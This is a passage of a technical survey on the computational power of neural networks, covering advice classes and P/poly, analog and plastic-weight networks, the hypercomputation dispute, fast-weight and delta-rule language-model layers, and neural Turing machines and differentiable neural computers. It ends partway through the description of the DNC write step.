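Advice is an extra string that depends only on the input's length. A function $\alpha$, which need not be computable, assigns a string $\alpha(n)$ to every length $n$. When a Turing machine with advice receives an input of $n$ symbols, it also receives $\alpha(n)$ on an extra tape and then computes as usual.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that ordinary Turing machines solve in polynomial time. P/poly contains the problems that they solve in polynomial time when given advice of length at most polynomial in the input length $n$. Equivalently, P/poly contains the problems that Boolean circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length.

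P/poly includes a version of the halting problem in which every pair of a Turing machine and an input has a number, and a string of $n$ ones stands for the question of whether the machine in pair $n$ halts on its input. One bit of advice per length is enough, because there is only one question of each length. Without advice, no Turing machine can solve this problem, because it could then solve the ordinary halting problem by converting each pair into its string of ones.

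But many computable problems are not in P/poly. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so a full list of answers takes $2^n$ bits, and for most problems the list cannot be compressed much.

### Fixed weights with infinitely many digits

Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, proved that saturated-linear networks with fixed real weights solve exactly the problems in P/poly in polynomial time. In exponential time they solve every problem.

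Siegelmann and Sontag show that the networks can do this much by writing a series of circuits, one for each input length, into the digits of one weight. The code uses base 9 but only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which leaves gaps like those in the base-4 stack code. An 8 marks the start of a circuit, a 6 the start of a layer and a 0 the start of a gate. The next two digits give the type of gate, and the rest show which gates in the layer below feed into it. For example, 022242 describes a NOT gate (22) that takes its input from the middle one of three gates (242).

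On an input of length $n$, the network works as follows:

1. It copies the weight into a neuron and shifts the digits out one by one, counting the 8s.
2. When it reaches circuit number $n$, it copies that circuit's digits into another neuron.
3. It simulates the circuit on the input, as a Turing machine would.

The retrieval takes 16 neurons, and fewer than 1,000 are enough for the simulation. All the other weights are rational. If the circuit for inputs of length $n$ has $S(n)$ gates, the network needs $O(n\,S(n)^2)$ updates, so circuits of polynomial size give polynomial running time.

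For problems outside P/poly, the weight can list the answers for all strings in order of length. The network may have to read as far as digit 2,097,150 to find the answer for a 20-bit string, and each additional bit in the string roughly doubles that distance.

Real weights probably don't make the well-known hard problems easy, however. If these networks could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, those problems would be in P/poly. As Siegelmann and Sontag point out, the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a series of classes above NP, each containing the one before, and most complexity theorists believe it does not collapse.

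### Weights that switch between two values

*Evolving Recurrent Neural Networks are Super-Turing* (Cabessa and Siegelmann, 2011) replaces the weight with infinitely many digits by a rational weight that changes over time. Its successive values encode $\alpha(1)$, $\alpha(2)$, $\alpha(3)$ and so on, and each lasts for a fixed number of updates. The network counts the $n$ symbols of its input, waits for the $n$th value and copies it. Each value has finitely many digits, but later values may need more and more of them.

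Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014), in *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that weights that switch between 0 and 1 are enough. Their network has two such weights. One spells out the advice strings bit by bit, with a 0 after each string. The other is 1 during a string and 0 at each separator, so that the network can tell where a string ends. If the advice strings begin with 10, 0 and 110, the weights take these values:

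| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice weight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marker weight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A part of the network with fixed rational weights pushes both sequences onto stacks. It waits until at least $n$ separators have passed, picks out $\alpha(n)$ and simulates the Turing machine that uses this advice. If the advice strings have polynomial length, the first $n$ of them combined do too, so the wait is polynomial. Cabessa and Strozecki later showed that a single switching weight is enough.

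More complicated changes add nothing, as long as the weights stay within fixed limits. In polynomial time, the different kinds of network solve these classes of problems:

| Weights | Fixed | Switching between two values | Changing in any way within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | P | P/poly | P/poly |
| Real | P/poly | P/poly | P/poly |

The neurons still store the tape as stacks, which requires unbounded precision, and the switching weights only supply a list from outside. The sequence of weights depends only on time, not on the input or on neural activity. This differs greatly from plasticity in the usual sense, where activity changes the synapses.

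### The halting problem in one weight

The unary halting problem needs neither stacks nor a second weight. Let $h_n$ be 1 if the machine in pair $n$ halts and 0 if it does not. The constant term of one neuron, which Cabessa and Siegelmann also count as a weight, takes the value $c(t) = h_t$ at time $t$. The input is a row of $n$ ones, so the input line $v$ is 1 from time 1 to time $n$ and 0 afterwards. Four neurons, all starting at 0, are then enough:

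$$p(t+1) = \sigma(c(t)), \qquad r(t+1) = \sigma(v(t)),$$

$$y(t+1) = \sigma(r(t) - v(t)), \qquad d(t+1) = \sigma(p(t) + r(t) - v(t) - 1).$$

Neuron $p$ holds the latest answer from the list, and $r$ remembers whether the input was still arriving one update ago. When the input has just ended, $r$ is 1 and $v$ is 0. Neuron $y$ then signals that the result is ready, and $d$ gives the result. Suppose that the list begins 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the input is 111:

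| Time | Weight $c$ | Input $v$ | $p$ | $r$ | Ready $y$ | Result $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two updates after the last symbol, the network outputs the third answer on the list, which is 1. Nothing in the network is specific to Turing machines, so with a different list, the same four neurons would decide any other set of whole numbers.

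This network solves a problem that no Turing machine can solve, but it is far from Turing complete. Its neurons only take the values 0 and 1, so it cannot check whether a string has as many a's as b's. The counting argument for finite-state networks still holds when the weights follow an arbitrary schedule, provided the strings being compared have the same length. The network would need a tape to be Turing complete as well.

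### Why polynomial time gives no more than P/poly

The proof in the other direction uses the fact that a network can read the digits of its weights only gradually. Suppose a network always answers within $T$ updates. Rounding its weights and activations introduces an error that grows by at most a constant factor per update, because the weights stay within fixed limits. If that factor is 4, for instance, two more bits of precision offset each additional update. A number of bits proportional to $T$ is therefore enough to keep the total error below 1/4.

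An output that should be 0 is then at most 1/4, and one that should be 1 is at least 3/4. One more neuron, which computes $\sigma(2x - 1/2)$, turns these values into exactly 0 and 1. The rounded network therefore gives the same answers as the original.

A Turing machine with advice can simulate the rounded network. For fixed weights, the advice consists of the first digits of each weight, which take a number of bits proportional to $T$. For changing weights, the advice lists every weight at every update, which takes a number of bits proportional to $T^2$. If $T$ is polynomial in the length of the input, the advice has polynomial length in both cases, so the problem the network solves is in P/poly.

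### Why a computable rule adds nothing

If a program can calculate the weights, the Turing machine no longer needs advice to simulate the network. Suppose all weights are rational and a program calculates each new weight from the time, the earlier weights and the activity of the neurons. The neurons start at rational values, and weighted sums and $\sigma$ keep those values rational. A Turing machine can therefore calculate every activation and weight exactly, update by update, until the network produces its output. This applies to STDP and any other programmable learning rule. Such rules can help make a network Turing complete, but they cannot enable it to compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

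Cabessa and Siegelmann say that rational-weight networks exceed Turing machines only if their pattern of plasticity is uncomputable. Similarly, a fixed weight like $\pi/4$ does not take a network beyond Turing machines, because a program can generate its infinitely many digits. A Turing machine simulating the network calculates as many digits as the number of updates requires.

### Weights with less information

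There are many levels between a computable weight and a completely arbitrary one. Balcázar, Ricard Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) attributed the power of real weights to the amount of information they contain. A real number can contain unlimited information, while Turing machines and rational-weight networks have finite descriptions. The three researchers graded the networks by the Kolmogorov complexity of their weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

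Cabessa and Strozecki extended this grading to changing weights. They measure how many bits one needs to reconstruct the first $n$ digits of a weight in polynomial time. For a changing weight, the digits are its successive values of 0 and 1. The fewer bits one needs, the less advice the weight is worth:

| Bits needed for the first $n$ digits | What the network solves in polynomial time |
|---|---|
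| A constant number | P |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Problems that need advice of about $\log n$ bits |
| Proportional to $(\log n)^2$ | Problems that need advice of about $(\log n)^2$ bits |
| No restriction | P/poly |

There is no highest power of $\log n$, and each class contains problems that the one before it does not. The proof counts the sets of answers that the advice can select. With $f$ bits of advice, a given machine can produce at most $2^f$ sets of answers for inputs of one length. But $f + 1$ inputs have $2^{f+1}$ possible sets of answers, so the machine misses at least one, and $f + 1$ bits can list the missing set. Repeating this with a different machine at each length gives a problem that no machine can solve with $f$ bits of advice. Separating classes of networks takes more than one extra bit, because a network uses the same digits of a weight for inputs of every length.

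The time limit matters for these definitions. The first $n$ answers to the unary halting problem can be compressed to about $\log_2 n$ bits by writing down only how many are 1. To recover the answers, one runs all $n$ machines until that many have halted. But no computable limit on the running time is enough for every $n$, so this compression does not count.

A network can also get uncomputable information from a biased coin. *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's laboratory at UMass Amherst, describes a network with rational weights and a coin that comes up 1 with a real probability $p$. No neuron receives $p$ itself, but the network can estimate it by counting how often the coin comes up 1. Cabessa and Strozecki's procedure uses up to about 2.6 million flips to estimate ten binary digits of $p$, and each further digit quadruples that number. In polynomial time, the coin therefore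 supplies only about $\log n$ bits of advice.

### The dispute over hypercomputation

Jack Copeland coined the term "hypercomputation" for computing functions that Turing machines cannot compute, according to the Brains Blog's *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006), which is sceptical of attempts to achieve it with real numbers. The logician Martin Davis had already criticised Siegelmann's networks. In *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he called the work "quite misleading". The networks compute a computable function of their weights, and a real number can encode any set of whole numbers, so it is no surprise that arbitrary real weights lead to arbitrary problems: "Non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs." Davis added that computable real weights give only computable problems, and that the infinite precision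 the networks require has nothing to do with the physics of working physicists. He repeated the objection in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004).

Davis disputes what the theorems mean, not the theorems themselves. The proofs support this criticism, since in each construction someone has to choose the digits or the switching sequence to match the problem. To build the four-neuron network, one would already need the answers to the halting problem.

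Siegelmann and Sontag argued in their 1994 paper that real weights matter because they represent physical quantities, such as resistances and friction coefficients, which affect a system even if nobody can measure or compute them exactly. They wrote that rational values would produce the same qualitative behaviour over any finite time, but that the long-term behaviour depends on the true values. They also suggested that limited precision might constrain observers rather than the system itself. Siegelmann (2003) likewise argued that the nervous system can use analog values and continuous time in ways that digital models cannot handle. However, Siegelmann and Sontag cautioned that their results might not be relevant to human cognition at all, because neurons are often taken to be imprecise.

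This reply explains how an uncomputable constant could influence a machine, but not how the constant would come to contain the answers to a problem anyone wants to solve. A resistor may well have an uncomputable resistance, but the digits of that resistance need not list which Turing machines halt.

Cabessa and Siegelmann based their defence on plasticity instead. They wrote that the continuum of real numbers is a "pure conceptualization of the mind", whereas plasticity is observable in nature. They think uncomputable patterns are likely in natural environments, which no man-made Turing machine controls, and they cite quantum randomness as another source.

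We can observe that synapses change, but not that the pattern of changes is uncomputable, because any finite record of weights is also the beginning of some computable sequence. Davis makes this point about hypercomputers in general in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*. The switching weights don't need infinite precision, but they still have to supply unlimited information over time.

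Fair coin flips do not let a network solve a chosen uncomputable problem either. If they set the weight in the four-neuron network, it will almost certainly decide an uncomputable set, the times at which the coin came up 1. But nobody can specify this set in advance, and a new series of flips would give a different one. If a rational-weight network with a fair coin solves a given problem with a probability of at least 2/3 on every input and always finishes within a known time, a Turing machine can solve it too, by trying all possible outcomes of the flips and taking the majority answer. The network could solve a particular uncomputable problem only if the coin's bias were itself uncomputable and contained the information needed for that problem.

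Cabessa and Strozecki leave open whether anyone could ever exploit this kind of power and regard it as a philosophical question.

### Noise in the plastic networks

In the 2014 paper, Cabessa and Siegelmann acknowledge that analog noise would remove all of the extra power. Their theorem extends the limits that Maass, Orponen and Sontag had found for networks with fixed weights to every kind of plastic network. With analog noise, these networks are at most as powerful as finite automata, and with Gaussian noise they are weaker still. Plastic networks with a source of random bits still have the power of P/poly. Cabessa and Siegelmann say that the kind of noise in real neural networks, and its effects, remain open questions.

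Their proof about analog noise seems to cover less than the theorem claims. It treats the weights as part of the network's state and assumes that a fixed function of the current state and input determines the next state. This assumption holds when the weights develop from the network's own noisy activity, but not when they follow an outside schedule, as in their constructions. The four-neuron network is a counterexample if its gates are slightly steeper, such as $\sigma(3x - 1)$ in place of $\sigma(x)$. Its neurons can then correct small errors at every update, so it still reads the right answer from the list. Noise does destroy the long stack codes, so the network can no longer do general computation with its advice.

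## Trained networks that rewrite their own fast weights

Some networks trained for practical tasks such as language modelling also have plasticity. They rewrite a matrix of weights, called fast weights, at every input symbol and use it as short-term memory. Gradient descent sets the ordinary, slow weights during training. These then stay fixed and determine what the network writes into the matrix. The rules for changing the fast weights are computable, so these networks cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, but it is less obvious whether they can compute everything that a Turing machine can.

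The idea of quickly changing weights goes back at least to Christoph von der Malsburg's 1981 work. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, credit Schmidhuber's own 1991 systems as the first in which a network learned by gradient descent to control such changes.

### Linear attention as a Hebbian rule

For each input symbol, the slow weights produce three lists of numbers: a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The simplest fast-weight network then updates its matrix by

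$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

and outputs $y_t = W_t q_t$. The term $v k^\top$, an outer product, is a matrix with the entry $v_i k_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. This is a Hebbian rule. In its most common form, as Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, explains, the synapse from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ changes in proportion to the product of their activities. The outer product makes this change at every synapse at once, with the key as presynaptic activity and the value as postsynaptic activity. One difference from biology is that the slow weights supply the value directly, whereas a real postsynaptic neuron's activity depends partly on the synapse itself.

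Schlag and colleagues showed that this update is the same as linear attention. A standard transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier symbols. It compares the query with every key, turns the results into percentages with a function called softmax, and averages the values accordingly. Without the softmax, the output is

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} v_j\,(k_j^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q_t.$$

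The sum in the large parentheses is $W_t$, so the network can discard the earlier keys and values and keep only this matrix, which stays the same size however long the text is. Practical versions also transform the keys and queries and may rescale the output, but they store their memory in the same way.

However, stored values can interfere with each other. Suppose the network stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Reading with (1, 0) then gives 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.2. Only keys at right angles to each other avoid this, and at most $d$ keys with $d$ entries can all be at right angles. The network also cannot replace a value. If it writes 7 under a key that already holds 5, it later reads 12.

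### The delta rule

To let the network correct its memory, Schlag and colleagues introduced DeltaNet, which uses the update

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

Here $W_{t-1}k_t$ is the value that the memory currently returns for the key. The network corrects a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference between this value and the new one. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published this error-correcting rule in 1960. It is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Wk - v\rVert^2$, so DeltaNet trains its fast weights while it runs.

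If the key has length 1, multiplying both sides by $k$ gives a simple formula for the value stored under that key:

$$W_t k = (1 - \beta)\,W_{t-1}k + \beta v.$$

With $\beta = 0$ the old value stays, and with $\beta = 1$ the new value replaces it completely, so writing 7 over 5 now gives 7. Nam and Seo (2023) also prove complete replacement for their version of the rule in *Neural Attention Memory*. Values under keys at right angles to $k$ do not change.

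### How a sign flip computes parity

In the original DeltaNet, $\beta$ is always between 0 and 1. If it can go up to 2, the network can also do something quite different from storing values. With $v = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, the formula becomes

$$W_t k = -W_{t-1}k,$$

so each update flips the sign of the stored value. This is enough to check whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. Take a network with a single fast weight that starts at 1, and let the key always be 1 and the value always 0. The slow weights only have to choose $\beta = 2$ for the symbol 1 and $\beta = 0$ for the symbol 0. On the input 10110, the weight changes as follows:

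| Symbol | $\beta$ | Weight afterwards | Number of 1s so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

The weight is −1 whenever the number of 1s is odd. It takes only two values, so the computation works at any input length and needs almost no numerical precision.

With $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and $v = 0$, each update multiplies the weight by a nonnegative number, so the sign cannot flip. A different $v$ does not help this one-weight network, because for any $v$ the update never reverses the order of two possible weights. The symbol 1 has to reverse that order, since it must swap the stored numbers that represent "even" and "odd".

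Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended this argument to larger matrices and several layers. One can write the delta rule as

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix in parentheses multiplies anything stored under $k$ by $1 - \beta$, which is one of its eigenvalues, and the other eigenvalues are 1. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a network with linear updates and fixed precision can compute parity at all lengths only if some layer has a negative or complex eigenvalue. Otherwise, during a long row of 1s, the stored numbers settle down or keep growing until fixed precision can no longer distinguish one step from the next. The correct answer, however, alternates forever.

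Linear attention can also count the 1s, but the count needs more and more digits, and the rest of the network would have to work out whether an arbitrarily large number is odd.

Doubling $\beta$ in the program is enough to let it reach 2, and this takes no extra compute. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet on parity with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 40 to 256. With this change, the best score from three runs rose from 0.017 to 1.000, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

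### From parity to every finite automaton

The same operation can swap two stored values. With the key $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, $\beta = 2$ and $v = 0$, the update exchanges the first two columns of $W$ and leaves the third unchanged. One layer can therefore track which of three cups hides a ball if every move swaps two cups. It cannot rotate all three cups in one update, because that takes two swaps.

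*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by making several delta updates per input symbol. With $m$ updates, one layer can carry out any rearrangement that moves up to $m + 1$ objects, and the running time grows in proportion to $m$. Extra layers can also substitute for extra updates. Siems and colleagues prove that two layers with one update each can track any sequence of rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, which for a triangle are the same as the rearrangements of three cups. But their trained networks needed three layers for that task.

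S4 and Mamba, two models with linear updates, cannot swap stored values in this way. They multiply each stored number by a separate factor and then add something new. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that such models can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by threshold circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth. Those circuits can multiply a long list of numbers, but tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements seems to be harder. This tracking problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class whose circuits can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, in which case S4 and Mamba cannot solve the problem for inputs of every length. The paper also shows that everyday tasks contain this problem, such as following chess moves that give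 only the starting and target squares.

*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, by Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, gives a related limit that does not depend on an unproved conjecture. At fixed precision, a single layer cannot track any group of reversible operations in which the order matters, even if the separate factors are complex numbers.

Finite automata can also merge states, which no rearrangement can do. For example, a reset symbol sends every state to the same one. With $\beta = 1$ and the key from the cup example, the delta rule replaces each of the first two columns with their average instead of copying one onto the other. Grazzi and colleagues handle merging by splitting the automaton into a chain of simpler ones, each of which only rearranges or resets its states, and giving each simpler automaton its own layer. Their construction may need exponentially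 many layers.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this growth in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*. In their RWKV-7 language model, each entry of the key has its own learning rate, and one update can copy one column onto another. They prove that a constant number of layers is enough to recognize every regular language. However, their trained models allow only part of the possible range of negative eigenvalues, because the full range made training unstable.

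These are the precision and depth that the other theorems assume, for automata with $|Q|$ states where a size is given:

| Theorem | Networks | Precision | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal | S4 and Mamba | Grows with the logarithm of the input length | Any fixed number | Cannot track all rearrangements of five objects, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹ |
| Shakerinava and colleagues | A separate complex factor for each stored number | Fixed | One | Cannot track reversible operations whose order matters |
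| Grazzi and colleagues | Linear updates without negative or complex eigenvalues | Fixed | Any fixed number | Cannot compute parity |
| Grazzi and colleagues | Up to $\lvert Q \rvert$ delta updates per symbol, $\beta$ up to 2 | Fixed | Up to $2^{\lvert Q \rvert}$ | Can simulate any finite automaton |
| Siems and colleagues | One delta update per symbol, $\beta$ up to 2 | Fixed | Two | Can track rotations and reflections of any regular polygon |

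### Why linear updates are not Turing complete in one pass

Delta-rule networks can do more than finite automata if their precision is allowed to grow. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that four-layer DeltaNet and RWKV-7 networks can multiply a sequence of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1, and check whether the top left entry of the product is positive. The entries of the product can grow exponentially with the number of matrices. For 100 matrices they can reach $3^{99}$, which has 48 digits.

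But Merrill, Jiang and colleagues also prove a limit on what any network with linear updates can compute, even one that calculates with exact fractions. In one pass over the input, such a network can solve only problems in the class PNC¹. A Turing machine can solve all of these using a working tape that grows only logarithmically with the input length. Many computable problems need more space, so none of these networks is Turing complete in a single pass.

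This limit comes from the same property that makes the networks quick to train. In a linear update, the matrix that multiplies $W$ depends on the current input to the layer but not on $W$. A computer can therefore calculate all these matrices first, multiply them in pairs, multiply the results in pairs, and so on. For a million symbols this takes about 20 rounds instead of a million steps. But a Turing machine's next move depends on what it has just read from its tape.

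The stack code of Siegelmann and Sontag makes the missing ingredient visible. Suppose one fast weight holds a stack of bits as a base-4 fraction, and the key is 1. A delta update with

$$\beta = \tfrac{3}{4}, \qquad v = \frac{2g+1}{3}$$

pushes the bit $g$, and the same $v$ with $\beta = -3$ pops it again.

The delta rule can thus perform both stack operations, given unbounded precision and a wider range of $\beta$. Existing models exclude $\beta = -3$ because they keep $1 - \beta$ between −1 and 1 to stop stored values from growing out of control. The more serious problem is that choosing $v$ for a pop requires the top bit, which is stored inside the weight. Later layers can read that bit, but a linear update has no path for returning it to the layer that chooses $v$.

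Merrill, Jiang and colleagues prove that a one-layer nonlinear recurrent network can simulate any machine with several stacks if its update is a small ReLU network and its precision can grow. They present this as a proof of Turing completeness, but they also show that these networks stay within polynomial time when they make one update per input symbol. To simulate every Turing machine, the network would have to keep updating after the input ends, as Siegelmann and Sontag's does. The network in their proof also stores its stacks in activations, not in fast weights.

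Merrill, Jiang and colleagues trained several networks to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. The graphs had up to 100 points during training and up to 300 in the tests. Only the nonlinear recurrent network remained nearly perfect on the larger graphs, while DeltaNet, RWKV-7, Mamba and a transformer became much worse.

### Networks that generate their own weight changes

Fast-weight networks can be nonlinear too. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, studied two examples. Recurrent DeltaNet feeds its last output back into the slow weights, so its next change to the memory can depend on what it has just read. The other network, the self-referential weight matrix, has no separate slow weights in its memory layer. One matrix produces the output and also the instructions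 for changing itself:

1. The matrix $W_{t-1}$ multiplies the input and produces an output, a key $k$, a query $q$ and a learning rate $\beta$.
2. The network reads two values from the same matrix, one with the query and one with the key.
3. It replaces a fraction $\beta$ of the value under the key with the value it found using the query.

As a formula, the change is

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta\,\big(W_{t-1}\phi(q) - W_{t-1}\phi(k)\big)\,\phi(k)^\top,$$

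where $\phi$ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the network keeps $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Training only sets the initial matrix $W_0$.

Both networks learned parity perfectly, including on strings longer than any in training. By contrast, DeltaNet got 11.8 per cent of the longer strings right and linear attention 0.2 per cent, where a string counts as right only if every prediction is correct. A network can therefore compute parity without $\beta = 2$. Recurrent DeltaNet, for example, can read its last output and write the opposite value with $\beta$ close to 1.

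Irie and colleagues do not prove that either network is Turing complete. They suggest that future work explore a link between self-referential weight matrices and self-modifying automata, which change their own transition rules as they run and are Turing complete in their least restricted form. For a matrix of fixed size, a proof of Turing completeness would have to assume unbounded precision and enough time to compute after the input ends.

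### Fixed matrices and training at test time

RWKV-7 stores its memory in blocks of 64 × 64 numbers. With 16 bits per number, one block holds 65,536 bits, which allows $2^{65536}$ states, or about $10^{19728}$. That is far more than any practical automaton needs, but by the counting argument the network is still a finite automaton, as is a network of fixed size and precision that rewrites its own learning rule.

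The same applies to memories that their designers describe as learning at test time, such as the recent Test-Time Training (TTT) and Titans. In these designs, the network adjusts its memory by gradient descent as it reads, usually one batch of symbols at a time. Titans also keeps a running average of its recent changes, called momentum. The momentum and the unfinished batch are part of the network's state, but both have a fixed maximum size. Such a network can learn new facts from its input, but after enough of them it must overwrite or blur old ones.

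This limit matters even when the number of states is far from astronomical. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that networks with linear updates are worse than transformers at tasks that require recalling many details, because their memory is bounded. Hybrid models therefore combine linear-update layers with attention layers, whose store of keys and values grows with the text.

A fast-weight matrix could also grow. Nam and Seo designed one with a column for each tape cell. Its read and write heads are keys that mark a position and can move one column left or right. None of the trained parameters depends on the number of columns, so the same network can run with a longer tape without retraining. Their implementation fixes the length before each run. If the program added a column whenever a head reached the end, the matrix would no longer limit the network to finitely many states, even with a fixed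 number of bits per entry. But the head positions would also have to stay exact, and Nam and Seo's heads can spread over several columns.

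## Neural Turing machines and differentiable neural computers

The neural Turing machine (NTM), which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) of Google DeepMind introduced in *Neural Turing Machines*, also uses a matrix with movable heads. They accepted that recurrent networks are already Turing complete when wired properly, but they wanted a network that could learn simple algorithms from examples. An NTM therefore keeps its data in a memory matrix outside the network. The network, called the controller, determines what to read and write. Two years later, a larger DeepMind team developed the NTM into the differentiable neural computer (DNC). Neither paper proves that its machine can simulate every Turing machine, and later publications disagree about whether these machines can.

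### One cycle of a neural Turing machine

The memory matrix $M$ has $N$ rows of $W$ numbers each. A Turing machine's head is always on exactly one cell, whereas an NTM's head spreads over all the rows at once. Its position is a weighting $w$, a list of $N$ numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The head reads the weighted average of the rows:

$$r = \sum_i w(i)\,M(i).$$

If the weighting is one-hot, with a 1 for one row and 0s for the rest, the head reads that row exactly. *A bit-by-bit guide to the equations governing differentiable neural computers* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2017) gives an example in which the weighting is spread over three rows. Row 2 of a four-row memory holds (0.2, 0.6, 1.2), and the weighting is (0, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The head reads (0.15, 0.475, 0.96), which is close to row 2 but includes a little of rows 3 and 4.

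The blur makes training possible because gradient descent has to measure how a small change in the controller would change the result. Pérez-Ortiz explains that a threshold neuron gives no such information, because its output is flat everywhere except at the jump from 0 to 1.

In each cycle, the controller receives the next input and whatever the heads read in the cycle before. Its outputs then move each head in four steps:

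1. **Content addressing.** The controller produces a key $k$ and a key strength $\beta$. The head compares the key with every row by cosine similarity $K$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A softmax turns the results into the weighting $w^c(i) = e^{\beta K(k,\,M(i))} / \sum_j e^{\beta K(k,\,M(j))}$.
2. **Interpolation.** A gate $g$ between 0 and 1 mixes this weighting with the head's previous one: $w^g = g\,w^c + (1-g)\,w_{t-1}$.
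3. **Shift.** Three numbers $s(-1)$, $s(0)$ and $s(1)$, which add up to 1, give the strength of a move back, no move and a move forward: $\tilde w(i) = \sum_j w^g(i-j)\,s(j)$. The rows form a ring, so a head that moves past the last row arrives at the first.
4. **Sharpening.** The head raises every weight to a power $\gamma \geq 1$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1: $w(i) = \tilde w(i)^\gamma / \sum_j \tilde w(j)^\gamma$.

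For example, suppose that a head is on row 2 of five rows and the controller moves it forward with $g = 0.05$, shift strengths of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, and $\gamma = 3$. If the key matches all rows equally well, the weighting changes as follows:

| Step | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous weighting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After interpolation | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
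| After the shift | 0.0575 | 0.0575 | 0.865 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After sharpening | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.9994 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

A write head then changes every row in proportion to its weight. It first erases and then adds:

$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) \circ (1 - w(i)\,e) + w(i)\,a.$$

The controller supplies the erase vector $e$, with entries between 0 and 1, and the add vector $a$. The symbol ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. If the weighting is one-hot and every entry of $e$ is 1, $a$ completely replaces the selected row.

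A head can jump to a row that matches the key, wherever it is, when $g$ is near 1, and moves from row to row regardless of their contents when $g$ is near 0. It can also jump to the matching row and move to an adjacent one in the same cycle, for example to find a label and read the item after it.

### One cycle of a differentiable neural computer

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne et al., 2016) lists three weaknesses of the NTM. Nothing prevents it from writing a new block of data over one still in use. It cannot mark rows as free for reuse. It can read data back in the order it was written only if the writes went to neighbouring rows, because a jump leaves no record of where the sequence continues. The DNC replaces the shift with mechanisms that track which rows are in use and the order in which they were written.

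The following equations are for a DNC with one read head. It has only one write head, and each cycle proceeds in this order:

**Usage.** Every row has a usage $u(i)$ between 0 and 1, which starts at 0. Writing to a row raises its usage. A free gate $f$ lets the controller release the row that the read head has just read:

$$u_t = \big(u_{t-1} + w^w_{t-1} - u_{t-1} \circ w^w_{t-1}\big) \circ \big(1 - f_t\,w^r_{t-1}\big).$$

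Here $w^w$ is the weighting of the write head and $w^r$ that of the read head.

**Allocation.** The DNC sorts the rows from least to most used. If $\phi(1), \phi(2), \ldots$ are the row numbers in this order, the allocation weighting is

$$a_t(\phi(j)) = \big(1 - u_t(\phi(j))\big) \prod_{i<j} u_t(\phi(i)).$$

Three rows with usages 1, 0.2 and 0.5 receive the weights 0, 0.8 and 0.1. If any rows have a usage of 0, the first of them in the order gets the entire weight. If every row has a usage of 1, all weights are 0, and the DNC cannot allocate anything until it frees a row.

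**Writing.** An allocation gate $g^a$ chooses between a fresh row and a row that matches a key, and a write gate $g^w$ determines whether to write at all:

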